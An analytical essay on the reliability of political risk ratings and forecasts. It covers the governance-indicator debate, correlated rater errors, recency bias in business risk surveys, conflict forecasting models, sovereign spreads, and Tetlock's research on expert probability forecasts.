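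Marcus Kurtz and Andrew Schrank argued in the *Journal of Politics* in 2007 that growth raises governance scores far more than good governance raises growth. Among about 100 countries, those that had grown faster over the previous two years had better scores for government effectiveness, even after allowing for income, education and population. Kurtz and Schrank took this as evidence that raters were giving countries credit for recent growth.

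Kaufmann, Kraay and Mastruzzi replied in *Growth and Governance* (2006). They repeated the test for all six scores in seven years and found a significant effect of recent growth in 32 of the 42 cases. They then used the logarithm of income, which fits the data better, and replaced the measure of education with school enrolment, which let them include about 150 countries. With these changes, recent growth had a significant positive effect in only 6 cases and a significant negative effect in 7.

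This is strong evidence that the original result was fragile, but Kaufmann and colleagues made the changes together, so their table doesn't show which change removed the effect. Kurtz and Schrank objected that enrolment is partly a result of good government. Kaufmann and colleagues replied that this made it a better control, because it captures some real differences in how well governments work, and that its correlation with the original measure was 0.85 anyway.

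Their second argument was that growth could be linked to scores without a halo effect. A competent government may produce decades of growth, and a country that has grown for decades has usually grown recently too. When they controlled for growth over the previous 20 years, recent growth remained significant in only one of five years. Long-run growth also predicted a separate measure of how professional a country's civil service was, which Kurtz and Schrank had praised as unlikely to reflect biased perceptions. That check is limited, because it covers only 31 countries at one date.

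Finally, they calculated that any halo was small, accounting for between 1.6% and 5.6% of the differences in government effectiveness between countries even by Kurtz and Schrank's own method. This is reassuring for someone choosing between countries but less so for someone watching a single country, because governments change slowly and a small effect of growth could account for much of the yearly change in its score.

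Kurtz and Schrank also argue that the rule of law score has a business bias. About two-thirds of its most heavily weighted sources are private investors or their advisers. The score covers property crime, contracts and the courts, but mostly leaves out the agencies that enforce labour and environmental law. In a Latin American survey, businesspeople trusted the police and courts less than other citizens did.

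Kaufmann and colleagues responded that such a bias would make businesspeople rank countries differently from other people. They compared a large survey of firms with other sources on government effectiveness and found these correlations:

| Source compared with the survey of firms | Correlation |
|---|---|
| BERI | 0.87 |
| Economist Intelligence Unit | 0.86 |
| Political Risk Services | 0.75 |
| World Bank's own ratings | 0.74 |
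| Survey of African citizens (23 countries) | 0.70 |
| Survey of Latin American citizens | 0.52 |

They blamed the low Latin American figure on a vague question about trust in government, and showed that the correlation rose to 0.77 when both surveys asked about the police. They had also found almost no sign that think tanks favoured governments that shared their politics.

Kurtz and Schrank reply that inferring accuracy from these correlations is circular, since sources with the same bias will also agree. They are right that agreement can't establish accuracy. But Kaufmann and colleagues had asked for a ranking by ordinary citizens that differed from the ranking by businesspeople, and Kurtz and Schrank didn't produce one, partly because few surveys of citizens exist.

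Neither side could settle whether the scores predict anything. Kurtz and Schrank had found that good scores for government effectiveness didn't lead to faster growth over the next two years. Kaufmann and colleagues answered that good institutions take much longer than two years to show results, and cited research linking them to growth over 25 years. In their later draft, Kurtz and Schrank used average growth from 1997 to 2004 and still found that a better rule of law score in 1996 didn't lead to faster growth.

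The commercial rater DRI worded its scores as forecasts, such as the likelihood of a fall in the quality of government staff that would lower growth within 12 months. In the same argument, Kaufmann and colleagues concluded after talking to DRI employees that this was "peculiar phrasing serving their own marketing purposes" and that DRI was really rating the present quality of the civil service.

By 2006, Italy's rule of law score had fallen to 0.37, from 0.97 ten years earlier, and Tunisia's was 0.38. Kurtz and Schrank suspect that the World Bank team had changed its definition. Another possible reason is that the team scales the scores to the same world average every year, so a country's score can fall because others have improved (GSDRC's summary of the debate, *The Worldwide Governance Indicators Project*). Italy's margin of error was 0.14, so the two countries' scores were effectively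 equal. Even so, the World Bank's combined sources had rated Ben Ali's police state as equal to Italy on the rule of law, and the EIU later ranked it as more stable than Italy. In *Worldwide Governance Indicators Project* (2007), Kaufmann, Kraay and Mastruzzi answered eleven criticisms from four papers and rejected all of them.

### What a tenth opinion adds

Kaufmann and colleagues defend combining many sources because the sources' errors tend to cancel out. This works less well when they make the same errors.

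Suppose ten raters score a country out of 100, and each rater's error has a standard deviation of 10 points, which is a variance of 10² = 100. Let ρ be the correlation between any two raters' errors. The variance of the ten errors added together has 10 terms of 100, one for each rater, and 90 terms of 100ρ, one for each rater paired with each of the other nine. Dividing the sum by ten to get the average divides its variance by 10²:

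variance of the average = (10 × 100 + 90 × 100ρ) / 100 = 10 + 90ρ

With n raters whose errors each have variance σ², the formula is σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

| Correlation between errors | Typical error of the ten-rater average | Equivalent number of independent raters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 points | 10 |
| 0.2 | 5.3 points | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 points | 1.8 |
| 0.8 | 9.1 points | 1.2 |

If raters' errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging one rating with nine others reduces the typical error from 10 points to 9.1. Averaging a thousand ratings would reduce it only to 8.9, because the error they all share doesn't cancel out.

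The correlation that matters here is between the raters' errors, which can't be calculated from the correlation between their scores alone. Suppose two raters' scores have a correlation of 0.8 and each has an error variance of 100. If the countries' true risk levels have a variance of 400, the errors could be completely independent, since 400/500 = 0.8. If the true levels have a variance of only 100, the errors must have a correlation of 0.6, since (100 + 60)/200 = 0.8. Averaging the two raters halves the error variance in the first case and reduces it by only a fifth in the second. To find out which case applies, a researcher has to compare the ratings with outside evidence, such as insurance claims or coups, and check how often the raters miss the same events.

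The World Bank's method makes shared errors harder to notice. It gives more weight to sources that agree with the others, so a rater that copied its rivals would probably gain influence over the final score. It also calculates the margins of error as if the sources were independent, which Kurtz and Schrank argue makes the published margins too small.

If the sources share errors, the World Bank's published margins of error would be too narrow. To test the effect, researchers repeatedly drew random 1996 rule of law scores for each country from within the margins and correlated one set of draws with another. With the published margins, the correlation was 0.91. It fell to 0.82 when they made the margins 50% larger and to 0.72 when they doubled them. For the poorer half of the countries, the correlations were 0.72, 0.54 and 0.40. The larger margins are assumptions, since no one has measured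 how far the sources share their errors, but the 0.72 for poorer countries is based on the World Bank's published margins.

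## Do business risk surveys follow the latest headlines?

Raters may also share errors because they all read the same news. Recency bias means giving too much weight to recent events when judging what will happen next. Business risk surveys, which ask executives, insurers or other experts which risks worry them most, are a good place to look for it because organisers run them every year and publish the results, and respondents answer from memory, without the fixed list of questions that guides an ICRG editor.

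### What respondents can and can't express

The best-known survey comes from the World Economic Forum, the Swiss organisation behind the annual Davos meeting. An appendix to its *Global Risks Report 2026* sets out the questions. In August and September 2025, 1,302 people from business, government, universities and civil society chose which of 33 risks was most likely to become a global crisis in 2026. They could then rate the severity of each risk from 1 to 7, over two years and over ten, and the Forum averaged the ratings. Rating every risk over both periods meant giving 66 scores, but the Forum kept any response that took at least two minutes and contained at least one substantive answer.

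Allianz Commercial's *Allianz Risk Barometer* (2026) surveyed a more commercial group of 3,338 people in 97 countries and territories, including the insurer's customers, brokers, and its own underwriters and claims experts. Respondents named up to three business risks they thought most important.

Neither organiser asked respondents for probabilities, and they can't be recovered from the results. Suppose 1,000 respondents all believe that a trade war has a 40% chance of becoming a global crisis next year and that an AI failure has a 35% chance. If each can choose only one risk, the trade war gets 100% of the votes. The result would be the same if they believed the chances were 4% and 3.5%. A Brier score can't be calculated without those probabilities.

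The risks are also defined too loosely to check against events. Damaging storms and heatwaves happen every year, so respondents who put extreme weather near the top can hardly be wrong. The World Economic Forum states in the preface to the 2026 edition that the report "does not offer predictions", but it still asked respondents which crisis was most likely.

An older question came closer to asking for a forecast. For the World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2020* (2020), respondents rated how likely each risk was to occur over ten years, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). They also judged whether certain risks would increase during 2020. About 73% expected the risk of recession in a major economy to increase, and a severe recession followed. But COVID-19 caused it, and infectious disease was not among the ten risks that respondents most often expected to grow. Scoring that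 answer as a success would credit respondents with foresight about the economy that they probably didn't have.

The Forum's separate poll of executives would be easier to test because it is about particular countries. More than 11,000 business leaders in 116 economies chose the most serious threats to their own country over the next two years. A researcher could check whether executives named civil unrest more often in the countries that later had it.

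Insurance brokers combine opinion with analysis. According to Insurance Journal, Aon's political risk map for 2012 graded 167 countries and territories on a six-step scale from low to very high. The grades drew on analysis by Aon and the consultancy Oxford Analytica, and on the views of 26 Lloyd's syndicates and other insurers that sold political risk cover. Unlike most of the Forum's respondents, these syndicates and insurers had money at stake. However, Aon marked 81 countries, almost half the total, as prone to political violence, a category that ranged from strikes to civil war. Another broker, Willis Towers Watson, polls large companies on whether politics has cost them money. Answers about past losses can in principle be checked, unlike a ranking of worries.

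### Rankings before and after an event

If respondents follow the news, a risk should rise in the Forum's rankings after it happens and fall again as people stop talking about it. The table tests this with four events.

| Event | Risk and measure | Last edition before | First edition after | Later editions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ebola epidemic in West Africa, 2014 | Infectious disease, by impact | Outside top 5 (2014) | 2nd (2015) | Outside top 5, 2016–2020 |
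| Russia's seizure of Crimea, 2014 | War between states, by likelihood | Outside top 5 (2014) | 1st (2015) | 4th (2016), then outside top 5 to 2020 |
| Covid-19, 2020 | Infectious disease, by impact | 10th (2020) | 1st (2021) | 26th of 33 as the likeliest crisis (2026) |
| Russia's invasion of Ukraine, 2022 | War between states, over two years | Outside top 10 (2022) | Outside top 10 (2023) | 5th (2024), 3rd (2025), 5th (2026) |

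The Forum has changed its questions and its list of risks several times, and it warns that the rankings may not be strictly comparable. A move of two or three places may therefore mean nothing, but the moves after Ebola, Crimea and Covid-19 were much larger.

Infectious disease was not among the ten most likely risks in the January 2020 edition of the World Economic Forum's Global Risks Report. Respondents had answered in autumn 2019, before anyone had reported the new virus, so they missed a risk that was not yet in the headlines. A year later, in *The Global Risks Report 2021* (2021), respondents ranked it first by impact and fourth by likelihood, and 58% called it a critical threat within two years, more than for any other risk.

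The January 2020 edition gave a better warning of a pandemic in its text than in its survey results. Its chapter on health systems warned that they were in danger of becoming unfit for purpose and that progress against pandemics was in doubt. In 2006 the Forum had also warned of a lethal flu, and pandemics were among the top five risks by impact in 2007 and 2008. They dropped off that list in January 2009, months before a new strain of flu caused a pandemic. After Covid-19, the Forum cautioned leaders against "planning for the last crisis".

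Concern about war between states fell similarly before 2022. In the 2021 edition, about half of the respondents expected such a war to become a critical threat in three to five years, but Russia invaded Ukraine 13 months after publication. The World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2022* (2022), published six weeks before the invasion, included mental health and digital inequality in its top ten threats for the next two years, but not war. Its respondents had an excuse, because they answered in the autumn of 2021, before American officials began warning publicly.

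In January 2023, almost a year into the largest war in Europe since 1945, respondents still did not rank war between states among the top ten risks for the next two years. They ranked the cost of living first and economic confrontation between states third. These rankings do not fit a simple account in which respondents follow the headlines, though respondents may have been reacting to news about prices at home, which the war had helped to push up.

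Allianz's respondents behaved in much the same way. Pandemics ranked 17th in January 2020 and second a year later. They fell to fourth in 2022, according to Allianz Commercial. By 2026 "human health risk", the category that now includes them, ranked 19th, chosen by 3% of respondents. Political risks and violence ranked 13th in January 2022, their lowest position of the past six years, just before Russia invaded Ukraine. They returned to the top ten in 2023.

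Respondents can choose only three risks each, so those who add a new worry must often drop an old one. Allianz Commercial's *Allianz Risk Barometer 2021* (2021) describes the pandemic as rising "at the expense of other perils". Climate change fell two places to ninth that year, although the virus had not made floods or droughts less likely. A falling rank therefore does not show that respondents think the risk has shrunk, and a company that cut its flood protection because of the 2021 ranking would have misread it.

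### Overreaction or sensible updating?

Some of these rises were justified. In January 2021, Covid-19 was killing more than 10,000 people a day, and by official counts it killed more people in 2021 than in 2020. Respondents who ranked infectious disease as their top short-term worry were right about the year ahead.

Their views of the longer term are harder to defend. Four flu pandemics began between 1918 and 2019, which gives a crude base rate of about 4% a year. Adding Covid-19 raises it to about 5%. A well-informed person might have raised the expected damage by more than that after seeing, for example, how badly governments coped. But the chance of a new pandemic can't have changed nearly as much as the rankings did, from 10th place to first and then to 26th. If first place was reasonable in 2021 as a view of the next ten years, 26th place in 2026 looks too low.

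Wars and coups are different because they tend to cluster. Soldiers overthrew Mali's government in August 2020 and again in May 2021, and Burkina Faso had two coups in 2022. An analyst who kept either country's risk score unchanged after the first coup would have ignored evidence. Iran and Israel fought a 12-day war in June 2025. Later that year, the Forum's respondents ranked armed conflict between states as the second most likely global crisis of 2026, and Allianz's respondents ranked political risks and violence seventh, their highest position ever. In February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. An insurer who had dismissed both survey results as a reaction to the summer's news would have made a costly mistake.

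Aon's 2012 map offers a rare chance to test such updates because the broker named the places whose ratings it changed. It raised the risk ratings of 21 countries and territories, including Egypt, Libya, Syria and Tunisia, which had all already had uprisings. It lowered the ratings of only Moldova, Ukraine and Uruguay.

By a rough count, soldiers or rebels overthrew four governments in the two years after the map appeared, in Guinea-Bissau, Mali, the Central African Republic and Egypt. Guinea-Bissau and Egypt were two of Aon's 21 (9.5%), while Mali and the Central African Republic were two of the remaining 146 countries and territories (1.4%). If Aon had picked its 21 at random, the chance of including at least two of the four would have been about 8%. This somewhat favors sensible updating, but four events are too few to settle the question. The Maldives, which was not on Aon's list, is a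 borderline case that would weaken the result if counted. Its president resigned in February 2012 and said he had done so at gunpoint.

The map's other changes were less successful. Aon raised its risk rating for the Falkland Islands in the year of the 30th anniversary of the war there, when Britain and Argentina were arguing loudly over the islands, but no fighting followed. It lowered its risk rating for Ukraine about two years before protesters drove out the president, Russia seized Crimea and a war began in the east.

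Even the two successful forecasts may reflect little judgment by Aon. Egypt and Guinea-Bissau had both been unstable shortly before, so assuming that unstable countries would stay unstable would have identified them too. If that assumption did as well overall, Aon's clients were paying for a useful summary of the previous year's events.

Stated probabilities would allow a more precise test. Suppose a firm normally gives a country a 4% chance of a coup in a year and raises it to 20% after a coup. If it does this 50 times and about ten of those countries have another coup within a year, the firm reacted correctly. If only five do, the true rate was 10%, so the firm was right to raise its estimate but raised it too far. If two do, a coup did not make another more likely, and the firm should have stayed at 4%. If 20 do, the firm should have raised its estimate further.

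Researchers could also check how quickly concern fades. If countries remain at higher risk for ten years after a civil war but respondents lose interest after two, the early decline is also recency bias. It is more dangerous for an insurer than the initial jump in concern, because it could lead the insurer to charge too little for a multi-year policy while the risk is still high.

A third check compares ratings after events that were equally serious but received unequal coverage. If ratings rise more after a televised revolt than after an equally violent one that few reporters could reach, the extra rise comes from the coverage. Bishop, a risk analyst at the World Economic Forum, pointed out in *What Egypt's unrest teaches us about (political) risk analysis* that the crowds in Cairo gathered mostly in one square, which let 24-hour news channels focus on them and perhaps exaggerate how far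 the unrest had spread.

Concern about a risk can also fall after a quiet period. In the Allianz survey for 2026, the share of respondents choosing natural catastrophes fell from 29% to 21%, and the category dropped from third to fifth. Allianz attributes this partly to a quieter hurricane season, the first in ten years in which no hurricane made landfall in the United States. Insured catastrophe losses still passed $100 billion for the sixth year running, and an Allianz researcher said awareness might fade when disasters are out of the headlines.

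One quiet season should change an estimate only slightly. If a coast averaged 1.7 hurricanes a year over ten years, an eleventh year with none lowers the average by 9%, to about 1.55. The share of respondents choosing natural catastrophes fell by 28%. The two percentages measure different things, and some respondents switched to AI because of new worries about it, so the gap doesn't prove a bias. But recency bias would also lower the share, and clustering of storms doesn't justify the drop, because a calm year does not make the next year's storms much weaker.

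The snap poll that *Institutional Investor* ran after Mubarak's fall has the same weakness as the annual surveys. It measured how alarmed people were in one week, and nobody later polled the same respondents on whether they had been too alarmed.

### A list that its publisher reviews

Every January, Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy founded by Ian Bremmer, publishes *Top Risks*, a list of ten political dangers for the coming year. The firm's own analysts write the list without conducting a poll. They name governments, leaders and disputes, so a reader can often tell in December whether a risk materialised. They also name "red herrings", risks that they think other people exaggerate. At the end of the year, Bremmer and his colleagues review the ten items through the firm's media company, GZERO Media, and explain in prose how each turned out, including some that they got wrong.

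This is more than the Forum or Allianz does, but the forecasters judge their own work. They have no published rule for what counts as a success, and they attach no probabilities to the ranks. In January 2022 the firm ranked Russia fifth, behind China's zero-Covid policy, the power of technology companies, the American midterm elections and China's domestic politics. Seven weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine. The forecast could count as a hit because Russia was on a list of only ten risks, or as a miss because four others ranked higher and the invasion turned out to be the largest geopolitical event of the year.

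The firm's record on Covid-19 is easier to judge. Its January 2020 list did not include a pandemic, and in March it published a revised edition for the coronavirus. The revision was sensible, and the firm left the original available for comparison. But a client who had planned the year around the January list got the correction after markets had fallen.

Bishop argued in 2011 that the average analyst's record hardly matters and that clients should look for the rare good one, as investors look for a good fund manager. To follow that advice, clients need a way to recognise good analysts. Investors can compare fund managers' published returns, but clients can't compare a consultancy's own review of its ten risks with a rival's review of ten different ones. An outside judge, with criteria fixed in January and probabilities attached to each item, would make such comparisons possible at very little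 cost.

### Where AI ranks, and what has followed

AI has risen fast in one of these rankings, fallen in another and barely moved in a third. The Allianz figures come from Allianz Commercial, and Eurasia Group's rank is for the AI item on its list.

| January edition | Allianz | Forum, severity over 2 years | Forum, severity over 10 years | Eurasia Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 14th | No separate item | No separate item | 3rd |
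| 2024 | 12th | 29th | 6th | 4th |
| 2025 | 10th | 31st | 6th | 8th |
| 2026 | 2nd | 30th | 5th | 8th |

Allianz's respondents were slow to respond to news about AI. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a year of intense coverage moved the category that included AI up by only two places. Two years later, the share choosing it jumped from 10% to 32%, but Allianz had also changed the label. Until 2025 the category was "New technologies", with AI as an example, and in 2026 it became "Artificial intelligence". Some of the new votes probably came from people who were already worried about AI but had not looked for it under the old name. Allianz could have measured this effect by showing half of the respondents the old label.

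The Forum's two-year ranking is the best evidence against the idea that respondents simply follow headlines. AI was in the news constantly from 2023 to 2025, and its rank stayed between 29th and 31st. Respondents seem to regard it as a serious danger for the 2030s. They also ranked it eighth among the likeliest crises of 2026, but votes were thinly spread beyond the first few risks, so eighth place took only 4% of 1,302 people, or about 50. A small group that is very worried about AI can produce that result while having little effect on the average severity rating, which put AI 30th.

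AI also fell from third to eighth in Eurasia Group's ranking over the same period, for reasons that may have nothing to do with AI. The list always has ten places, so AI drops whenever the analysts find other risks more pressing, as they did with American politics and foreign policy. The AI item also changed from year to year, so the drop is not a revised forecast of a single event. In 2023 the item concerned the use of AI to spread disinformation and strengthen autocrats, in 2024 the failure of governments to regulate the technology, and in 2026 the harm that AI companies might do to their own users.

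The Allianz ranking does not currently match the insurer's losses. In its 2026 article *AI Risk*, Allianz reports few clearly confirmed AI-related losses and writes that AI would not be among the largest causes of loss based on claims alone. Its AI-related claims include cases against directors accused of exaggerating what their companies' AI can do. It also reports growing disputes over the use of copyrighted material to train models.

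Allianz expects losses to grow substantially, because claims usually lag behind the adoption of a new technology. Cyber risk partly supports this. It ranked eighth in the barometer a decade ago and has been first for five years. It now produces large claims, and ransomware alone made up 60% of the value of those above €1 million in the first half of 2025. But cyber is only one example, and it is easy to pick in hindsight. Pandemics reached second place in the same survey and then fell out of the top ten.

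The explanation would also be hard to prove wrong. Allianz gives no date by which the losses should appear, and it describes a large "grey area" in which AI probably contributed to a fraud or cyberattack but nobody can prove it. If claims stay low, the losses may be late or hidden in other categories. Allianz could fix this by stating now what share of its claims it expects AI to cause by, say, 2029, and how it will decide whether a claim counts. Specialised surveys of AI experts sometimes ask for dates and probabilities.

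## Do models, markets or forecasters who state probabilities do better?

Instead of political risk ratings, a bank can use statistical models, government bond prices, forecasters who state probabilities or, more recently, AI systems that do the same. These methods produce probabilities, or figures that can be converted into probabilities, so anyone who keeps the forecasts can score them against what happened.

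The main tests of these methods left out commercial political risk ratings, so a buyer has to compare the methods with ratings indirectly, across different events and years. The closest to a direct comparison is Hu and colleagues' statistical model, which identified many of the next year's downgrades by credit analysts. But those downgrades were themselves analysts' decisions, not events such as defaults or coups.

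### Models of instability and conflict

The best-known model comes from the Political Instability Task Force. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) covers civil wars, collapses of democracy and mass killings that began between 1955 and 2003. The model uses only four facts about a country: its type of government, its infant mortality, whether several of its neighbours have armed conflicts, and whether its government discriminates against a minority. Two years ahead, it was over 80% accurate in distinguishing countries that became unstable from those that stayed stable.

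Goldstone and colleagues matched each outbreak with a few stable countries, so instability was much more common in their sample than in the world. Suppose a model covers 160 countries for ten years, or 1,600 country-years, and instability begins in 30 of those country-years. If the model is right about 80% of the unstable cases and 80% of the stable ones, it would catch 24 of the 30 and raise 314 false alarms. Only about 7% of its warnings would be correct. But the base rate is just under 2%, so the risk after a warning would still be almost four times the average, and an insurer could charge for that difference.

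Type of government was the strongest predictor. The most dangerous type was a partial democracy in which factions fought over power. The Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU) built the same pattern into its 2009 index, which gave Tunisia and Egypt no risk points for regime type. Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues later reran the Task Force's model on different periods in *The Future Is a Moving Target* (2020). The model predicted best between 1995 and 2004, the years Goldstone and colleagues had used to test it, and relatively poorly afterwards. The Arab uprisings explain only part of the decline. Well-known models of nonviolent uprisings and of armed conflict had similar trouble, and Bowlsby and colleagues conclude that the causes of instability change over time.

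This is a serious weakness in any formula fitted to old data. In principle, an analyst can notice that dictatorships have become less stable and change a score the same week, while a modeller must wait for enough new revolutions to re-estimate the formula. The EIU's experience shows that human raters don't always use this advantage.

Jay Ulfelder, one of Goldstone's co-authors, reported on a tournament that compared several statistical techniques for forecasting political change up to two years ahead. *Forecasting Political Instability* (2012), a post on the political science blog The Monkey Cage, quotes the main results. Most techniques gave similar forecasts when the modellers had the same theory and data, and familiarity with the data improved accuracy. The forecasts separated high-risk from low-risk countries well, but none was very precise. Rating firms claim to sell rankings of roughly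 that quality, and the inputs to such statistical models are largely free.

Newer systems forecast how much violence there will be and where. The Violence Early Warning System (VIEWS), run by researchers in Sweden and Norway, publishes monthly forecasts of deaths in armed conflict up to 36 months ahead. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) describes VIEWS as the field's leading benchmark and compares it with a new model, ShapeFinder, which looks for past patterns of fighting that resemble the present one. The comparison covers Africa and the Middle East in four six-month periods in 2022 and 2023, and ShapeFinder used only data from before each period. The paper uses six months because three may be too short for anyone to act on a warning, while twelve probably exceeds the limit of reliable prediction from recent patterns of violence.

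VIEWS published its forecasts live and tuned its model for the full 36 months, whereas the ShapeFinder team designed its test after the events. Researchers who already know what happened can unintentionally choose settings that fit those outcomes.

The VIEWS team avoided that problem in a prediction challenge. According to *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models* (2024), which describes one entry, teams had to forecast deaths in every country for each month from July 2024 to June 2025, before that period began. They also had to state how uncertain they were. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (2024) explains that a single number is not enough because tension can last a long time before it turns into fighting, so the best single forecast for a tense but peaceful country is usually about zero.

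Suppose a country has a 95% chance of no deaths next month and a 5% chance of 2,000. The most likely figure, zero, hides the danger, and the average, 100, almost certainly won't happen. An insurer needs to know about the 5% chance of 2,000 deaths. Researchers can score a forecast that gives these probabilities by treating every possible threshold as a separate yes-or-no question, such as whether deaths will exceed 10 or 1,000, and adding up the squared errors. This extends the Brier score from yes-or-no events to amounts.

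VIEWS is far more specific than the ICRG's internal conflict score, which does not estimate how many people are likely to die or when. But VIEWS covers only armed violence. A firm worried that a government will cancel its mining licence or block its profits would learn little from a forecast of battle deaths, and insurers depend most on judgment for losses from cancelled licences and blocked profits.

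### What a bond price says about political risk

Governments of poorer countries usually pay higher interest than the United States to borrow in dollars. The difference, called the sovereign spread, reflects lenders' fear of not being repaid. It changes daily and is free to look up. Bekaert and colleagues used it to convert a political risk rating into a number that investors can use in their calculations.

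Take a project that will make one payment, CF, next year. Let r be the ordinary discount rate and p the chance of a political event that wipes out the whole payment. An investor can either lower the expected payment or raise the discount rate by a political risk spread, s, and the value today should be the same:

CF × (1 − p) / (1 + r) = CF / [(1 + r) × (1 + s)]

CF and 1 + r cancel, which leaves 1 + s = 1/(1 − p). Therefore:

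s = p / (1 − p), and in the other direction, p = s / (1 + s)

If p is 10%, s is 0.10/0.90, or 11.1%. For a $100 million payment and a 5% discount rate, the first method gives $90 million/1.05 and the second gives $100 million/(1.05 × 1.111). Both come to $85.7 million.

An investor can't use the whole sovereign spread as s, because lenders also worry about debt, recessions and bonds that are hard to sell. Bekaert and colleagues therefore used a regression to predict the spread from American credit conditions, features of the bonds, the country's economic and financial ratings, and its ICRG political rating. They calculated what share of the predicted spread came from the political rating, then applied that share to the actual spread. On average, about a third of the spread was political.

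The table shows some of their results for December 2009. The last column applies the formula above to the political part of the spread, ignoring a small adjustment for how Bekaert and colleagues measured it.

| Country | Total spread (percentage points) | Political share | Political part (percentage points) | Implied yearly chance of total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venezuela | 10.41 | 31% | 3.22 | 3.1% |
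| Iraq | 4.47 | 38% | 1.71 | 1.7% |
| Ukraine | 9.89 | 15% | 1.47 | 1.4% |
| Argentina | 6.60 | 11% | 0.75 | 0.7% |
| Egypt | 0.42 | 100% | 0.42 | 0.4% |

Using Venezuela's whole spread would give a probability of 9.4%, three times as high. Bekaert and colleagues estimate that companies that make this mistake overstate their discount rates by two to five percentage points and may therefore turn down good projects.

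Egypt had the lowest spread of the 32 countries 14 months before Mubarak lost power. Lenders foresaw the revolution no better than the raters did, and arguably worse than PRS, which ranked Egypt in the riskiest quarter of the world in 2010. However, Egypt kept paying its debts, so its bondholders had little reason to charge for the risk of a revolution. A foreign factory owner in Cairo faced different dangers from a foreign lender, but the method assumes that those dangers are similar.

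The implied probabilities also depend on how much the investor loses in an event. The formula assumes that the investor loses everything, so its 1.7% for Iraq in 2009 looks far too low as the chance of any political trouble. If a typical event cost a fifth of the year's payment, the same spread would imply a chance of about 8.4%. Lenders may also demand extra interest for bearing a risk they dislike, which would push the implied probability above the true one.

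The political part of the spread is also imprecise. The regression missed the actual spread by an average of 1.34 percentage points, while the political part was under one point for most countries. Scaling the result to the actual spread corrects the total but not an error in the political share. The ICRG rating determines that share, so any error by PRS's editors carries over into the result. For countries without suitable bonds, Bekaert and colleagues estimated the political spread from the rating alone. Fourteen months before its own uprising, Bahrain got 0.43 points by this method, almost the same as Egypt.

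The political spread therefore puts a price on a rating and can't serve as an independent alternative to it. Bekaert and colleagues tested the ICRG ratings against insurance claims and news without using the spreads. They also compared two commercial products by how well each explained spreads. When they replaced the ICRG score in the regression with PRS's Coplin-O'Leary forecasts for 18 months or five years ahead, the regression still explained 71% of the variation in spreads. If the explicit forecasts contained extra information about the future, bond traders either did not have it or did not think it mattered to lenders.

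Daily prices can still help show when a country's risk changes, which is what the ratings do worst. But emerging-market spreads often move with American credit conditions. After 2000 their correlation with the spreads on risky American corporate bonds was 0.57, so a rise in one country's spread is weak evidence about that country until it is compared with the rise elsewhere.

### Political experts who gave percentages

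For Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on politics and economics gave probabilities for events one to five years ahead. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, reports that specialists beat random guessing but struggled to beat well-informed people from other fields, or a simple rule that extended past frequencies, when forecasting changes of leader, government policies and economic indicators. The paper rejects the common summary of the book, that experts do no better than chimps throwing darts.

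This result is uncomfortable for rating firms, because changes of leader and policy are much of what they claim to judge. Their analysts may be better than Tetlock's experts, but the firms have not published scored forecasts that would show it.

Tetlock's later Good Judgment Project showed that some people can do much better. Between 2011 and 2015 the research agency of the American intelligence services ran a forecasting tournament, mostly on questions that would be settled within a year. The project, which won the tournament, recruited thousands of volunteers, trained some, put some into teams, and selected the most accurate 2% as "superforecasters". In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than the other volunteers looking 100 days ahead. The common claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts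 with access to secrets by about 30% is less certain, since it comes from a newspaper report of an unpublished comparison.

Evidence from superforecasters also shows that grades discard useful information. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues rounded nearly 900,000 forecasts from the tournament to coarser scales, such as the seven verbal categories that intelligence analysts use. This made the forecasts less accurate, and the best forecasters lost the most accuracy. An analyst who can tell a 3% risk from an 8% risk can't convey the difference with a letter grade or ten-point band that covers both.

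Tetlock and colleagues also scored much longer forecasts, which matter because most insurance policies and factories last longer than a year. In 1988 and 1997 they had asked small groups of specialists and generalists to estimate the chance, over 5, 10 and 25 years, that each of about 20 countries would openly declare that it had nuclear weapons. In 1997 they had also asked about secessions and border changes in 40 cases. By 2022 they knew all the outcomes.

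The table gives Brier scores for the forecasters and for two baselines. The base rate is a hard baseline to beat here, because the forecasters could not have known it in advance.

| Event | Years ahead | Base rate | No change | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared nuclear weapons | 5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| | 10 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| | 25 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
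| Border change or secession | 5 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| | 10 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| | 25 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

On nuclear weapons, the specialists' skill relative to the base rate was about 67% at ten years and 50% at 25 years. Their average forecast that a country would declare itself a nuclear power within 25 years was 72% for the countries that did and 9% for the others. On borders, specialists did no better than anyone else, and everyone's skill fell to about 12% by 25 years.

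The nuclear result is impressive but rests on only three countries: India and Pakistan, which tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea, which did so in 2006. Four specialists took part in 1988 and eleven in 1997. The baseline also gives Sweden the same chance as Pakistan, so some of the measured skill is knowledge that any attentive newspaper reader had. But the non-specialists had most of that knowledge too, and the specialists still beat them with about a minute for each country. This suggests that expertise helps where the signs are technical and build up slowly, as they do when a country works toward a bomb but usually don't before a regime collapses.

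Stated probabilities also let a researcher check whether a forecaster's numbers agree with each other. If the risk stays the same in each period, the chance of at least one event over T periods is:

P = 1 − (1 − f)^T

Here f is the chance in one period. A forecaster who gives a 20% chance within five years should give 1 − 0.8² = 36% within ten and 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% within 25. Tetlock and colleagues found that forecasts differed from this rule by an average of eight percentage points. An insurer can use the same formula to convert a 2% yearly chance of expropriation into an 18% chance over a ten-year policy, but can't do this with a score of 62.

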